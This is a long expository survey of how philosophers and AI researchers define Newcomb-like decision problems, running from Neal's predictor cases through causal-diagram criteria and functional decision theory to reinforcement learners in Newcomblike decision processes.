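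*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) describes a game show on which an oracle called Cassandra interviews contestants in advance and predicts their choices with 99 per cent accuracy. A single working parent takes one box and wins $1 million, while the next contestant's classmates scoff at her for leaving $1,000 behind. The next contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra's only question to her was about her studies. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and mutters that she would have left with nothing if she had taken only that box.

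Neal points out that she is right. From Cassandra's single question and her classmates' reaction, she can work out before choosing that the box is empty. Taking one box would get her nothing and taking both gets her $1,000, so she should take both under EDT as well as CDT. Even philosophers who favour one box should usually take both in her position, although the story seems to make fun of philosophers who take both.

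Neal tries to repair the story by supposing that she has just begun her studies, after a career in military intelligence, and does not know what other philosophy students think. Her choice may then be evidence of what they would do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But if she thinks her unusual past sets her apart from them, she can learn little about herself from Cassandra's record with philosophy students, because Cassandra could be right 99 per cent of the time without being able to predict former intelligence officers at all.

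Viger and colleagues do not need the single question for their own argument. They assume that Cassandra succeeds by responding to signs the player may be unaware of. The player's psychological make-up then influences both the prediction and the choice, so they conclude that the choice is not independent of what is in the box and that the player should take only one box. They compare the choice to the follow-through of a golf swing, which comes after the club has hit the ball but which a golfer cannot omit without spoiling the stroke. A common cause would explain why the choice is evidence about what is in the box, but it would not make the choice a cause of what is there. A causal decision theorist could therefore accept the whole account of Cassandra's method and still take both boxes.

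Private knowledge remains the main obstacle to building such a case. A participant may think of an argument for taking both boxes that seems unusually clever to her, and doubt that anyone who knew only her category could have foreseen it. Neal suggests using narrow categories and keeping them secret. He concedes that only an experiment could show whether a real participant would meet (k), and that nobody is likely to run one. Neal therefore answers Bermúdez with a complete description of a predictor and an explanation of the probabilities that holds for participants who know fairly little about themselves or about how others choose.

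Neal argues for taking both boxes in these cases. He says that if the participant knew exactly how her choice and the prediction were connected, she would take both. Since this is true of every possible connection, she should also take both when she does not know which one is real. Ahmed had already rejected this kind of reasoning. The agent's act is a symptom of what is in the box before she has the information but not afterwards, so Ahmed thinks she faces two different problems and may rationally choose differently in them. An evidential decision theorist can still accept Neal's conditions and his predictor and take one box.

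### Participants who randomise

Nozick stipulated in his 1969 essay that the predictor leaves the second box empty if the agent lets a random event decide. Neal finds this as unmotivated as leaving it empty if she uses logarithms while deliberating. But if participants may randomise in a way that the predictor cannot foresee, (i) and (k) can come apart. He supposes that half the participants take one box with a probability of 0.8 and half with a probability of 0.2, and that the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly. Among 1,000 participants, we should expect these results:

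| | Prediction | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 who one-box with probability 0.8 | One box | 400 | 100 |
| 500 who one-box with probability 0.2 | Two boxes | 100 | 400 |

The prediction is right for 400 of the 500 people who take one box and 400 of the 500 who take both, so condition (i) holds with R at 0.8. But a participant who has settled on a probability of 0.8 knows that the predictor has foreseen one box. For her, the prediction is certain to be correct if she takes one box and certain to be wrong if she takes both, so (k) fails. Neal therefore considers a weaker condition, (k′), under which nothing she knows may change her probability that the prediction will be correct, without supposing either act. She meets it:

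P(correct | B) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

On its own, (k′) has the defect Levi found in overall accuracy, since a predictor who says "two boxes" to everyone could satisfy it. Condition (i) excludes that predictor, but (i) and (k′) together still do not guarantee a dependence between the final act and the contents. In Neal's example, the participant who has chosen 0.8 knows the box is full. If she could reconsider before acting on the random result, both theories would recommend taking both boxes.

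The dependence lies one step earlier, in her choice of a probability. If she chooses 0.8, the box is full and her expected payoff is $1,000,200. If she chooses 0.2, the box is empty and her expected payoff is $800. EDT recommends 0.8. CDT recommends 0.2 because, whatever the box contains, that choice makes her more likely to collect the extra thousand. Neal also mentions a variant, due to Scott Aaronson, in which the predictor foresees the participant's probability p of taking one box and puts in the million with that same probability. EDT then recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, although the predictor may be right only half the time about the participant's final choice.

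The opposite failure is possible too. Neal describes an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody and fills every box if most people in the population take one. Suppose that a participant knows that the share of one-boxers is either 0.8 or 0.2, finds the two equally likely, and considers herself typical. By Bayes' rule, if she takes one box, her probability that the share is 0.8 becomes:

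(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

If she takes both, her probability that the share is 0.2 likewise rises to 0.8. Condition (k) therefore holds with R = 0.8. But for an observer who knows the true share, the predictor is right about everyone who makes one choice and wrong about everyone who makes the other, so (i) fails.

EDT nevertheless values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000, while CDT recommends taking both. The case is Newcomb-like for the participant because she does not know which prediction the predictor has made for everybody. A definition that applies to an agent's choice must therefore use the agent's own conditional probabilities, and the predictor's record matters only through its effect on them. The impersonal problem also removes a familiar argument for one-boxing, that people who take one box end up richer. Everyone finds the same thing in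 the second box, so those who take both always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one.

### When the participant might be the prediction

Neal thinks that a predictor who is almost certain to be right, as Nozick wanted, would undermine the problem. He doubts that statistics about categories could yield an accuracy of, say, 0.9999, since a person's choice may depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or her pencil breaks during a calculation. To be that accurate, the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts in detail, along with the room around her. Neal assumes a functionalist view of the mind, on which any process that works as a person's mind does is conscious. The simulation would then have experiences just like hers, so someone deliberating about the boxes could not tell whether she was the person or the simulation.

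If she is the simulation, the predictor has not yet filled the real boxes, and her decision will cause the predictor to put in the million or leave it out. She can no longer be sure that her choice has no effect on the contents. Suppose that she wants the real participant to have the money, whichever of the two she is. Taking one box costs $1,000 if she is real and gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half, so under CDT the advantage of taking one box is:

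0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

EDT also recommends one box, so the theories agree. CDT favours one box whenever her probability of being the simulation is above about 0.001, so the result does not depend on equal probabilities. Neal says one could treat her uncertainty as a breach of condition (j), which requires participants to believe the set-up is as described. He holds that no valid Newcomb problem would then have a nearly perfect predictor.

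The argument is open to several objections. A simulation that cared nothing for the real participant could ignore the possibility of being a simulation, and the usual conflict would return. Neal finds it hard to make sense of such indifference in someone who is never sure whether she is the simulation or the participant. Someone who thinks that a simulation would have no experiences can be certain of not being one, and Neal would then treat the case like prediction by categories. High accuracy also may not require simulation. If people in sufficiently narrow categories nearly always chose alike, statistics would be enough. Neal's examples of stray memories and broken pencils show only that some participants would be unpredictable. More than one in 10,000 participants would have to be unpredictable to keep the accuracy below 0.9999.

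Even if it succeeds, the argument affects few of the cases that Lewis had in mind. His replicas included beads on an abacus, which no one could mistake for herself, and his threshold was barely above one half. Neal's conditions exclude artificial participants. He notes that a predictor could predict a program on a digital computer perfectly by running a copy of it in an identical artificial environment, but he regards that as a different problem from the one about human choice.

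### Yesterday's choice as the predictor

A person's own earlier choice could serve as a replica without any simulation. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz imagines that an experimenter gives someone a pill and then tells her that it will stop her from forming memories for the next few minutes. In front of her are a transparent box with $10 in it and an opaque box that holds $1,000 or nothing. Whatever she takes will go to her favourite charity. The experimenter says that she faced the same choice yesterday, after taking the same pill, and that the opaque box contains $1,000 today only if she took just the opaque box yesterday. She has seen the experimenter make the offer to other people, some of them on many successive days, and foresee their choices correctly.

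The pill removes the memory that would otherwise screen off today's choice from what is in the box. Schwarz does not claim that such a pill exists, but he argues that the subject only has to believe the story, so the experimenter could hire actors to play the other people. He thinks many people would give the story a credence above 0.8.

EDT would recommend leaving the $10 even on much weaker assumptions. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure of the story and that, if it is true, her two choices match with probability 0.9 whichever way she chooses today. If the story is false, her choice carries no information about the box. The probability difference is then 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.64, well above the payoff ratio of 0.01. The recommendation would be the same if her credence in the story were as low as 2 per cent.

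The case also requires the experimenter to convince the subject that today's round is the last. She has seen people receive the offer on successive days, so she may expect another round tomorrow. If she thought the chance of one was above 1 per cent, CDT too would recommend leaving the $10.

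## Definitions that use causal diagrams (2009–2026)

A *causal diagram* has a node for each variable in a problem and an arrow for each direct causal influence. It distinguishes what an act affects from what the act merely indicates, even when a single decision involves both. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the mathematics, and several writers have used it to define Newcomb-like problems.

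### Observing an act and setting it

In the smoking lesion case, one arrow runs from the lesion to smoking (by way of the urge) and another from the lesion to cancer. No arrow runs from smoking to cancer. Each variable has a probability given the variables with arrows into it, and multiplying these gives the probability of any combination:

P(lesion) × P(smoking | lesion) × P(cancer | lesion)

Someone who *observes* that a person smokes uses all three factors. In the invented population, half of the smokers have the lesion, so the risk of cancer given smoking is:

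P(cancer | smokes) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275

Only about 6 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion, and the same sum gives them a risk of about 0.076.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, whatever its usual causes would have produced. In the formula, it deletes the factor P(smoking | lesion), and in the diagram, it erases every arrow into smoking. The rest stays as it was, so 20 per cent of people still have the lesion. Pearl marks an intervention with the word "do":

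P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

P(cancer | do(abstain)) = 0.14

EDT still uses the observed risks, while CDT uses the risks under intervention. If smoking is again worth 1 and cancer −10, the expected utility under CDT is −0.4 for smoking and −1.4 for abstaining.

A researcher could in principle estimate the second pair of risks with a randomised trial. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add that when there is a predictor, the experimenter must assign the acts from outside the system so that the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. Otherwise the predictor would fill the boxes to match, and the trial would seem to show that taking one box produces the million. EDT needs only records of what similar agents did and what they received.

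### The criterion

Yudkowsky, in *Newcomblike decision problems*, a page last edited in 2016, describes these as problems in which a choice correlates with the outcome by some pathway other than the physical consequences of the act. His examples of such pathways are a predictor, a partner who resembles the agent, and genes that affect behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues likewise call a problem "Newcomblike" when an action gives evidence about the world beyond its causal effect. Let O be an outcome, A an act open to the agent and B everything she knows when she chooses. The criterion is then that, for some A and O:

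P(O | A and B) ≠ P(O | do(A) and B)

The difference must come from a *back-door path*, a route between act and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the act. In the lesion case, the path runs backwards from smoking to the lesion and then forwards to cancer. An intervention on smoking cuts this path, and knowledge can also block it. An agent who feels the urge to smoke has a cancer risk of 0.336 whether she observes her act or sets it, so she does not face a Newcomb-like problem.

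In Gilbert's game, the agent chooses first and a mindreader then guesses the choice. The only path in the causal diagram runs from the choice to the guess to the prize, so observing the choice gives the same probabilities as setting it. The diagram therefore distinguishes this game from Newcomb's problem.

The criterion also covers acts that cause some of the harm. Suppose that smoking adds five percentage points to everyone's risk of cancer. The observed risks are 0.325 for smokers and 0.076 for non-smokers, while the risks under intervention are 0.19 for smoking and 0.14 for abstaining. EDT recommends abstaining, which it values at −0.76, over smoking, at −2.25. CDT recommends smoking, which it values at −0.9, over abstaining, at −1.4. Lewis's 1981 description of a small good and a great evil excludes this case because it puts the evil wholly beyond the agent's influence. The diagram criterion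 includes it because most of the observed difference in risk still comes through the lesion.

A difference in probabilities need not change which act comes out best. Return to harmless smoking, but let the pleasure of smoking be worth 3 instead of 1:

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, using observed risks | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| CDT, using risks under intervention | 1.6 | −1.4 |

Both theories now recommend smoking, although the probabilities have not changed. They also agree if smoking adds 20 percentage points to the risk and its pleasure is worth 1, but then both recommend abstaining. The diagram criterion counts all these cases as Newcomb-like, so it is wider than a definition that requires the theories to disagree. Yudkowsky writes that Newcomblike problems force splits between decision theories, but the pathway he describes does not guarantee a split.

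A back-door path also doesn't guarantee a difference in probabilities. If a second gene made people more likely to smoke and less likely to get cancer, the paths through the two genes could cancel out. A diagram shows where a non-causal dependence could come from, but showing that it exists requires the probabilities.

The criterion also applies regardless of why the path exists. Talbott's *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* set apart cases where the predictor makes her forecasts come true by interfering with the choice. The diagram for such a case has an arrow from the prediction to the choice. Setting the choice cuts that arrow, while observing the choice still gives evidence about what she put in the box. By the diagram criterion, the case is therefore as Newcomb-like as the ordinary one. Excluding it requires an added condition about the agent's freedom to deliberate.

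Interventions become harder to interpret when the agent already has evidence about what she will choose. Suppose a smoker in the lesion population, before she decides, hears from a trustworthy source that there is a 90 per cent chance she will smoke. Her probability of having the lesion rises from 0.2 to about 0.46, and her risk of cancer under either intervention rises from 0.14 to about 0.26. But if setting her act means overriding its usual causes, it is unclear how she should use evidence about what those causes will produce. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern uses causal models to construct new Newcomb problems of this kind and argues that existing interventionist versions of CDT have trouble with them and need a new way of updating on such evidence.

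### One story or two games?

Newcomb told the physicist Gregory Benford, with whom he published several papers, that he would take only the closed box because there was no point in fighting a godlike being. Benford later came to think that the question has no answer as it stands. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) argues that the standard story fits two incompatible probabilistic models, and that each side of the dispute has one of them in mind.

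Write y for the agent's choice and g for the prediction. The rules of probability allow two ways of factoring their joint distribution:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Wolpert and Benford describe two reasoners, Fearful and Realist, who make different assumptions about what the predictor and the agent control. Fearful assumes that the predictor fixes P(g | y), the accuracy of the prediction g for each choice y, and that the agent fixes P(y). If the accuracy is high enough, the agent does best by taking one box. Realist assumes that the predictor fixes P(g) and that the agent fixes P(y | g), which the agent can make the same for both predictions. The agent then does best by taking both boxes.

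To prove that the two models conflict, they suppose that the predictor is right with probability 0.9 for each choice, as in Fearful's model, and that the agent takes both boxes with probability 0.75.

| | Takes both | Takes one |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted both | 0.675 | 0.025 |
| Predicted one | 0.075 | 0.225 |

When the predictor has predicted two-boxing, the agent takes both boxes with probability 0.675/0.7, or about 0.96. When it has predicted one-boxing, the agent takes both with probability 0.25. Realist's model requires both probabilities to be 0.75. In general, they can be equal only if the predictor's accuracy is exactly one half or the agent is certain to make one particular choice.

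The fuller version of *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* examines three ways of merging the models. Two allow the players to make choices that no joint distribution can satisfy, and the third is equivalent to Realist's game. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the question is not properly posed unless it specifies which game the agent is playing. They also call perfect prediction irrelevant, because the conflict arises at any accuracy above one half. Accuracy still affects the recommendation, since Fearful takes one box only if the forecasts are accurate enough.

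A 2020 version of the argument, offered as a correction of their proof, relies on the fact that probabilistic independence is symmetric. If the choice is independent of the forecast, then the forecast is independent of the choice. On this account, two-boxers accept that the choice is independent of the forecast because the forecast does not cause the choice, while one-boxers deny that the forecast is independent of the choice because the forecast is accurate, so the two sides contradict each other. The 2020 version also redraws the two-boxer's diagram, with an arrow from the forecast to the payoff and none between the forecast and the choice.

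Causal independence does not imply probabilistic independence. In the lesion case, smoking has no effect on cancer but is correlated with it. A two-boxer can likewise hold that her choice has no effect on what is in the boxes and still accept the predictor's whole record. She need not adopt Realist's model, in which the predictor has no ability to predict her choice. If the predictor forecasts "both" with probability p whatever the agent does, the forecast is right with probability p for people who take both boxes and 1 − p for people who take one, so Lewis's probability difference is zero. Wolpert and Benford come close to conceding that Realist's predictor lacks this ability when they imagine a "prediction" made after the choice. They write that Realist in effect assumes the agent can hide the choice completely, so that the predictor "can only guess randomly".

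Neither game is Newcomb-like by the diagram criterion. In Realist's game, the choice and the prediction are independent. Wolpert and Benford say in a footnote that in Fearful's game the choice causally influences the prediction, which makes it Gilbert's game. They find only these two possibilities because their models contain only two variables. MacDermott and colleagues add a third, the agent's predisposition, with one arrow to the choice and another to the prediction. With this common cause, the prediction can be 90 per cent reliable given each choice and still stay the same when someone sets the choice from outside. The same diagram then supplies both sides' probabilities, and the remaining disagreement is about which probabilities should guide the agent.

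### Payoff tables and causal structures

Problems with the same kind of causal diagram can have very different payoffs. A 2021 classification of Newcomb-like problems therefore uses two features, the payoff for each pair of act and state and the causal structure that correlates them. Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus can share a causal structure, since in both a predictor responds to an earlier condition of the agent, but Death in Damascus has no dominant act. Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem both have one, but act and state are linked by a predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem and by a bodily condition in the smoking lesion problem. Because these features are separate, an analyst can drop Bermúdez's requirement of dominance without changing the causal part of the definition.

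The same classification sorts decision theories by the point or points of intervention whose causal effects are relevant to rationality under each theory. In the common-cause diagram of Newcomb's problem, intervening on the act does not change the boxes' contents, but intervening on the earlier predisposition does. The contents therefore depend only evidentially on the act but causally on the predisposition. According to the classification, some decision theories imply a conflict between notions of rationality that all matter. For example, taking both boxes might be the rational act even though it is better to be the kind of person who takes one.

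### Predicting an act and predicting a rule

MacDermott and colleagues make the predisposition more precise with *mechanised* causal graphs. Each ordinary variable gets a second node for its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's *decision rule*. In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule influences both the decision and the mechanism behind the prediction, so observing the decision gives evidence about the rule, and therefore about the prediction and the payoff. Setting the decision by intervention removes the arrow from the rule to the decision and leaves only the decision's effect on the payoff.

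In the original problem, an agent who doesn't randomise has only two rules, one for each act, so it hardly matters whether the predictor foresees her act or her rule. It matters when both boxes are transparent and the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing, because she then has four possible rules. One perfect predictor is supposed to foresee her act, and fills the second box if and only if she will take only one box. Another foresees only how she would respond to a full box, and fills it if and only if she would take just that box.

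| Agent's decision rule | Predictor of the act | Predictor of the response to a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever she sees | Full | Full |
| Take both whatever she sees | Empty | Empty |
| Take one only if the second is full | Full or empty would both fit | Full |
| Take one only if the second is empty | Neither fits | Empty |

An agent who follows the last rule, taking both boxes if the box is full and one if it is empty, makes the first kind of predictor wrong every time. Nobody can therefore stipulate that the predictor is accurate and also leave her free to follow that rule. The same holds even if the predictor is only 99 per cent accurate for each act. In a causal diagram, this conflict appears as a loop in which the decision influences the prediction and the prediction, which the agent can see, influences the decision.

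One solution is to forbid such rules. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to require that every accurate prediction depend on the agent's decision rule rather than on her decision. The second predictor meets this requirement, because how an agent would respond to a full box is part of her rule. An agent with the last rule finds the second box empty, takes only that box and gets nothing, but the prediction of how she would respond to a full box was correct.

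The transparent version is not Newcomb-like at the moment of choice, because seeing the contents blocks the back-door path. EDT and CDT then both recommend taking both boxes. But the contents depend on the rule the agent follows, which is why some definitions refer to how an environment responds to a policy instead of an act. Neal's participants who randomise are in a similar position once they have chosen a probability.

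Intervening on a decision rule instead of an act raises a new question about what the intervention changes. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs with identical source code. Intervening on one program's rule could mean changing only the result of compiling that copy. The source code is then a common cause of both rules, and one program's rule is evidence about the other's without influencing it, so the choice of a rule is Newcomb-like. Intervening could instead mean changing how the code compiles wherever it runs, which also changes the other program's rule. The evidence and the influence then coincide, so the choice is not Newcomb-like. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to discover the effects of the second kind of intervention by observation and experiment.

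### The agent's model and the facts

A diagram may describe the world or what an agent believes about it, and most definitions leave this open. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, separates the two with *structural equations*, which state how each variable is determined by its causes. For the lesion case they are:

lesion := f₁(ε₁)

act := f₂(lesion, ε₂)

cancer := f₃(lesion, act, ε₃)

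utility := f₄(act, cancer, ε₄)

The sign ":=" means that the right side causally determines the left. Each ε stands for all the other factors that affect the variable on the left. One complete set of values for the ε terms describes one agent, and the distribution of these values describes the population. An intervention deletes the equation for the act and puts a fixed act into the remaining equations.

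U is utility, and U(a) is the utility an agent would have if something set her act to a. E(U | A = a) is the average utility among people who in fact do a, and E(U(a)) is the average if everyone did a. Sjölander adds a variable M for the agent's model of these equations. An agent who follows EDT picks the act with the highest E(U | A = a) according to M, and one who follows CDT picks the act with the highest E(U(a)) according to M. Either agent's model may be wrong.

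The diagram criterion can therefore classify the same problem differently depending on whether the diagram represents the facts or the agent's beliefs. In the original lesion population, smoking is harmless, but a woman who knows the observed risks might believe that smoking causes the whole difference in risk. In her model, the probabilities are the same whether the act is observed or set, so she sees an ordinary health decision. Under both EDT and CDT, she should abstain, so she gives up the pleasure of smoking for no benefit.

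In the reverse case, smoking does raise the risk from 0.076 to 0.275, but a man believes that a lesion explains the correlation, so his model of the problem is Newcomb-like even though the actual problem is not. CDT recommends smoking because he mistakenly believes that his risk is 0.14 either way. EDT recommends abstaining, which happens to be the better act. Shafir and Tversky's participants also had a Newcomb-like model of a problem that was not Newcomb-like, if they believed the fictitious program was real and thought its record applied to them.

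What each theory recommends depends on the agent's model, but how well the recommendation turns out depends on the facts, which vary with who is in the population. Sjölander points out that if everyone followed EDT or CDT, the lesion could influence smoking only by affecting which theory people followed or what they believed. If all the followers of one theory also had correct models of the population, they would all choose the same act, so smoking and cancer would not be correlated among them. A real lesion case requires people who choose in some other way, much as Neal's predictor requires a population that includes both one-boxers and two-boxers.

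Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem has an arrow to the prediction from the decision theory that the agent follows, though none from the act. He asks which theory a policymaker should promote, for instance through education, and assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor foresees two boxes if everyone follows CDT, minus that probability if everyone follows EDT. With x in the small box and z as the large prize, followers of CDT would on average receive x − zΔ more than followers of EDT. They come out ahead if:

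Δ < x/z

The right side is the payoff ratio, 0.001 in the standard problem. The inequality resembles Lewis's threshold, but Lewis compared probabilities given each act, while Δ is the effect of changing people's decision theory. A predictor who relies only on age, sex and education might be right about 90 per cent of both one-boxers and two-boxers, which gives a probability difference of 0.8. Teaching everyone EDT would not change these traits, so Δ would be zero and followers of EDT would each receive $1,000 less than followers of CDT. If the predictor instead used signs that the training changed, such as eye movements or brain activity, and Δ were 0.5, followers of EDT would receive $499,000 more.

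## Definitions in which the world depends on the agent's policy or program (2010–2026)

Unlike a lesion, a good predictor responds to how the agent reasons, but a causal diagram can represent both in the same way, as routes from a choice back to an earlier cause. From about 2010, several writers, most of them interested in artificial intelligence, looked for a definition that used the difference the diagram leaves out. Some asked whether anything else in the world computes what the agent computes. Others asked only whether outcomes depend on the agent's policy, the rule that generates its acts.

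### Two systems with the same answer

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it is trying to model. They call problems "Newcomblike" when they involve "another part of the environment that behaves like you", which may be a very similar agent or a good enough model or simulation. In their example, two robots run the same source code and have had the same experiences, and each could treat its decision as steering only itself or both robots.

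In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) had already proposed an account of what links such systems. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure what the other shows, although neither affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviours *subjunctively depend* on it. An agent's way of deciding is also a function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an act. A psychological twin computes the same function, and a reliable predictor has an accurate model of it.

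Lewis's replicas already included working models and beads on an abacus, as long as they corresponded to the agent "in the right way". Subjunctive dependence specifies what the right way is, and it does not require a shared history. If humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree, even if there were no common cause to show in a diagram.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, encountered this limit of causal diagrams. His diagram of a Newcomb-like problem divides the history of the world into the agent's causal future, which the act may influence, and its causal past, which may influence the act. The act is therefore evidence about the past. In a footnote, he set aside the case of an agent who plays against a copy. The agent and its copy share source code, and in an ordinary causal diagram,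 knowing this common cause would screen off one decision from the other. But an agent can know its own code without yet knowing what the code will do in this case, so its decision is still evidence about the copy's. Oesterheld suggested adding a node for the output of the abstract algorithm, with arrows to both decisions.

He thought that which decision theory an agent uses probably makes no difference in most situations, but that AI might expose the differences more often. Successful software usually exists in many copies, and copyable source code makes it easy to set up Newcomb's problem or a Prisoner's Dilemma against a replica. In 2024, Oesterheld and others published a dataset of test questions for language models that also treats similarity between agents as central. Its main example of a Newcomb-like problem is an agent who interacts with a similar agent and has to consider that the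 other will probably reason in similar ways.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, also point out that agents with the same source code have logically connected decisions, but they do not include this connection in their definition. Their main structural requirement is that P(s | a) ≠ P(s) for some event s that the act a does not causally affect. It is close to Lewis's structural definition and covers lesion cases as well as predictor cases. Their everyday examples are spouses who predict their partners' faithfulness and employers who predict their employees' trustworthiness.

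### Predictors and lesions

Yudkowsky and Soares use shared computation to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion case. In their *functional decision theory* (FDT), an agent considers, for each option, what would be true if its decision function returned that option. A reliable prediction would change with the function's output, but the cancer would not.

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
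|---|---|---|
| EDT | Take one box | Abstain |
| CDT | Take both boxes | Smoke |
| FDT | Take one box | Smoke |

To show that the cases differ, they use an argument that Yudkowsky gave in 2010. A causal decision theorist is offered two binding commitments. One would make her take one box, and takes effect before the predictor makes a forecast. The other would stop her from smoking, and takes effect before any cancer spreads. She should accept the first, because it will lead the predictor to fill the box, and refuse the second, because it would not protect her from cancer.

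This test depends on when the predictor gathers information. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. CDT still recommends taking both boxes at any later time, since a commitment made then comes too late to affect the forecast. The commitment test therefore groups this predictor with the lesion case, however accurate the forecasts are. The same is true of Neal's buildable predictor, which sorts people by traits such as birthplace and brain volume. Similarity in reasoning may still matter in Neal's case, if the people whose choices set the rates for a category reason as the participant does. Lewis's conditions include all these predictors whether or not such similarity matters.

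A definition based on shared computation is therefore narrower than those based on probabilities, but writers have not applied it consistently. Yudkowsky's own list of Newcomblike problems includes a version of the lesion case, in which a parasite makes people enjoy petting cats.

Deciding whether two systems compute the same function is also harder in general than it is for the calculators. Suppose one program works out from the payoffs that it should cooperate, while another prints "cooperate" whatever the payoffs are. They give the same output on this input, but the second would have printed "cooperate" even if the first had concluded that it should defect, so it doesn't seem to be a twin. To exclude it, we have to ask what it would do if the first program's function returned "defect" for this input. But if the function returns "cooperate", it does so by logical necessity, so the question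 is like asking what would follow if 6288 and 1048 did not add up to 7336.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of reasoning about such impossibilities, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They consider the difficulty technical, since mathematicians can reason about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. This is some reassurance to an agent who has to decide, but it is less useful for a definition, which needs a rule for which pairs of systems count that good mathematical instincts do not supply.

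Demski and Garrabrant raise a similar question about agents that are only partly alike. They describe the idea that an agent has complete "logical control" over exact copies of itself, and that this control drops off sharply as the correlation weakens, but they leave open how this would work.

### Outcomes that take the policy as an input

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues avoid these questions by assuming nothing about what is inside the environment. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. The standard model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the agent acts in some state, receives a reward and moves to another state. The probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the act. Here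 "state" means the agent's current situation, not an unknown fact that bears on the outcome.

A *Newcomblike decision process* (NDP) has five components, (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is a finite set of states.
- A is a finite set of acts.
- T(s, a, π) gives the next state, possibly at random, when an agent with policy π does a in state s.
- R(s, a, s′, π) gives the reward for moving from s to s′ by doing a. It may also be random, but it has upper and lower limits.
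- γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and less than 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards.

The policy π gives the probability of each act in each state. This model differs from an MDP only in that T and R take π as an argument. T and R are also defined for acts that the agent never takes under π, so we can ask what would happen if an agent whose policy is always to take one box took both boxes.

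Under the literal definition, every MDP counts as an NDP, one in which T and R do not depend on the policy. To serve as a criterion for Newcomb-like problems, the definition must also require that, for some state and act, T or R differs between two policies.

Bell and colleagues express Newcomb's problem as an NDP with a single state and no later rewards. The small prize is 5 and the large one is 10. The predictor foresees the agent's policy, not the act. If the agent's policy is to take one box with probability p, the second box is full with probability p. The expected rewards are:

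E(one box) = 10p

E(two boxes) = 5 + 10p

The policy itself earns, on average:

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of taking one box (p) | Reward for one box | Reward for two boxes | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. But the average payoff rises with p, so the best policy is to always take one box. In the old dispute, two-boxers compare the acts within a row of this table, while one-boxers compare rows.

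The agent's policy is evidence about the box's contents, as with Neal's participants who randomise. Once the policy is known, the act gives no further evidence. An agent with p = 0.5 finds the box full half the time, whichever act the random draw produces.

### What a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues studied how standard learning algorithms would behave in such an environment. A *value-based* learner estimates the future reward from each act in each state, corrects these estimates by experience, and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. The quantity q_π(a | s) is the true expected value of doing a in state s for an agent with policy π. The policy is *strongly ratifiable* if, in every state, each act it takes with positive probability has the highest q_π available there. The term comes from ratificationism, the view in decision theory that a decision is rational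 only if the act it selects looks best assuming one has made that decision.

Their main theorem concerns a learner whose policy converges. If the learner chooses the act it estimates to be best with a probability that approaches 1, and its estimates approach the true values for its final policy, then that policy is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. The argument is that if the final policy chose an act that was worse than another, the estimates would eventually reflect this, and the learner would move away from that policy.

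In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. Suppose a learner starts by nearly always taking one box. It receives about 10 each time, but when it occasionally takes both it receives about 15. It therefore takes both more often, the predictor fills the box less often, and the rewards fall. Once it takes both boxes nearly every time, it receives about 5, and almost nothing when it occasionally takes one. It therefore keeps taking both, although it would receive twice as much if it nearly always took one.

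Ratifiable policies can also be good. Bell and colleagues describe a coordination game in which the other player draws an act from the agent's own policy. Both players receive 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b* and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b* and choosing *a* with probability 1/3 are all strongly ratifiable. Their average rewards are 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively, and no policy averages more than 2 or less than 2/3.

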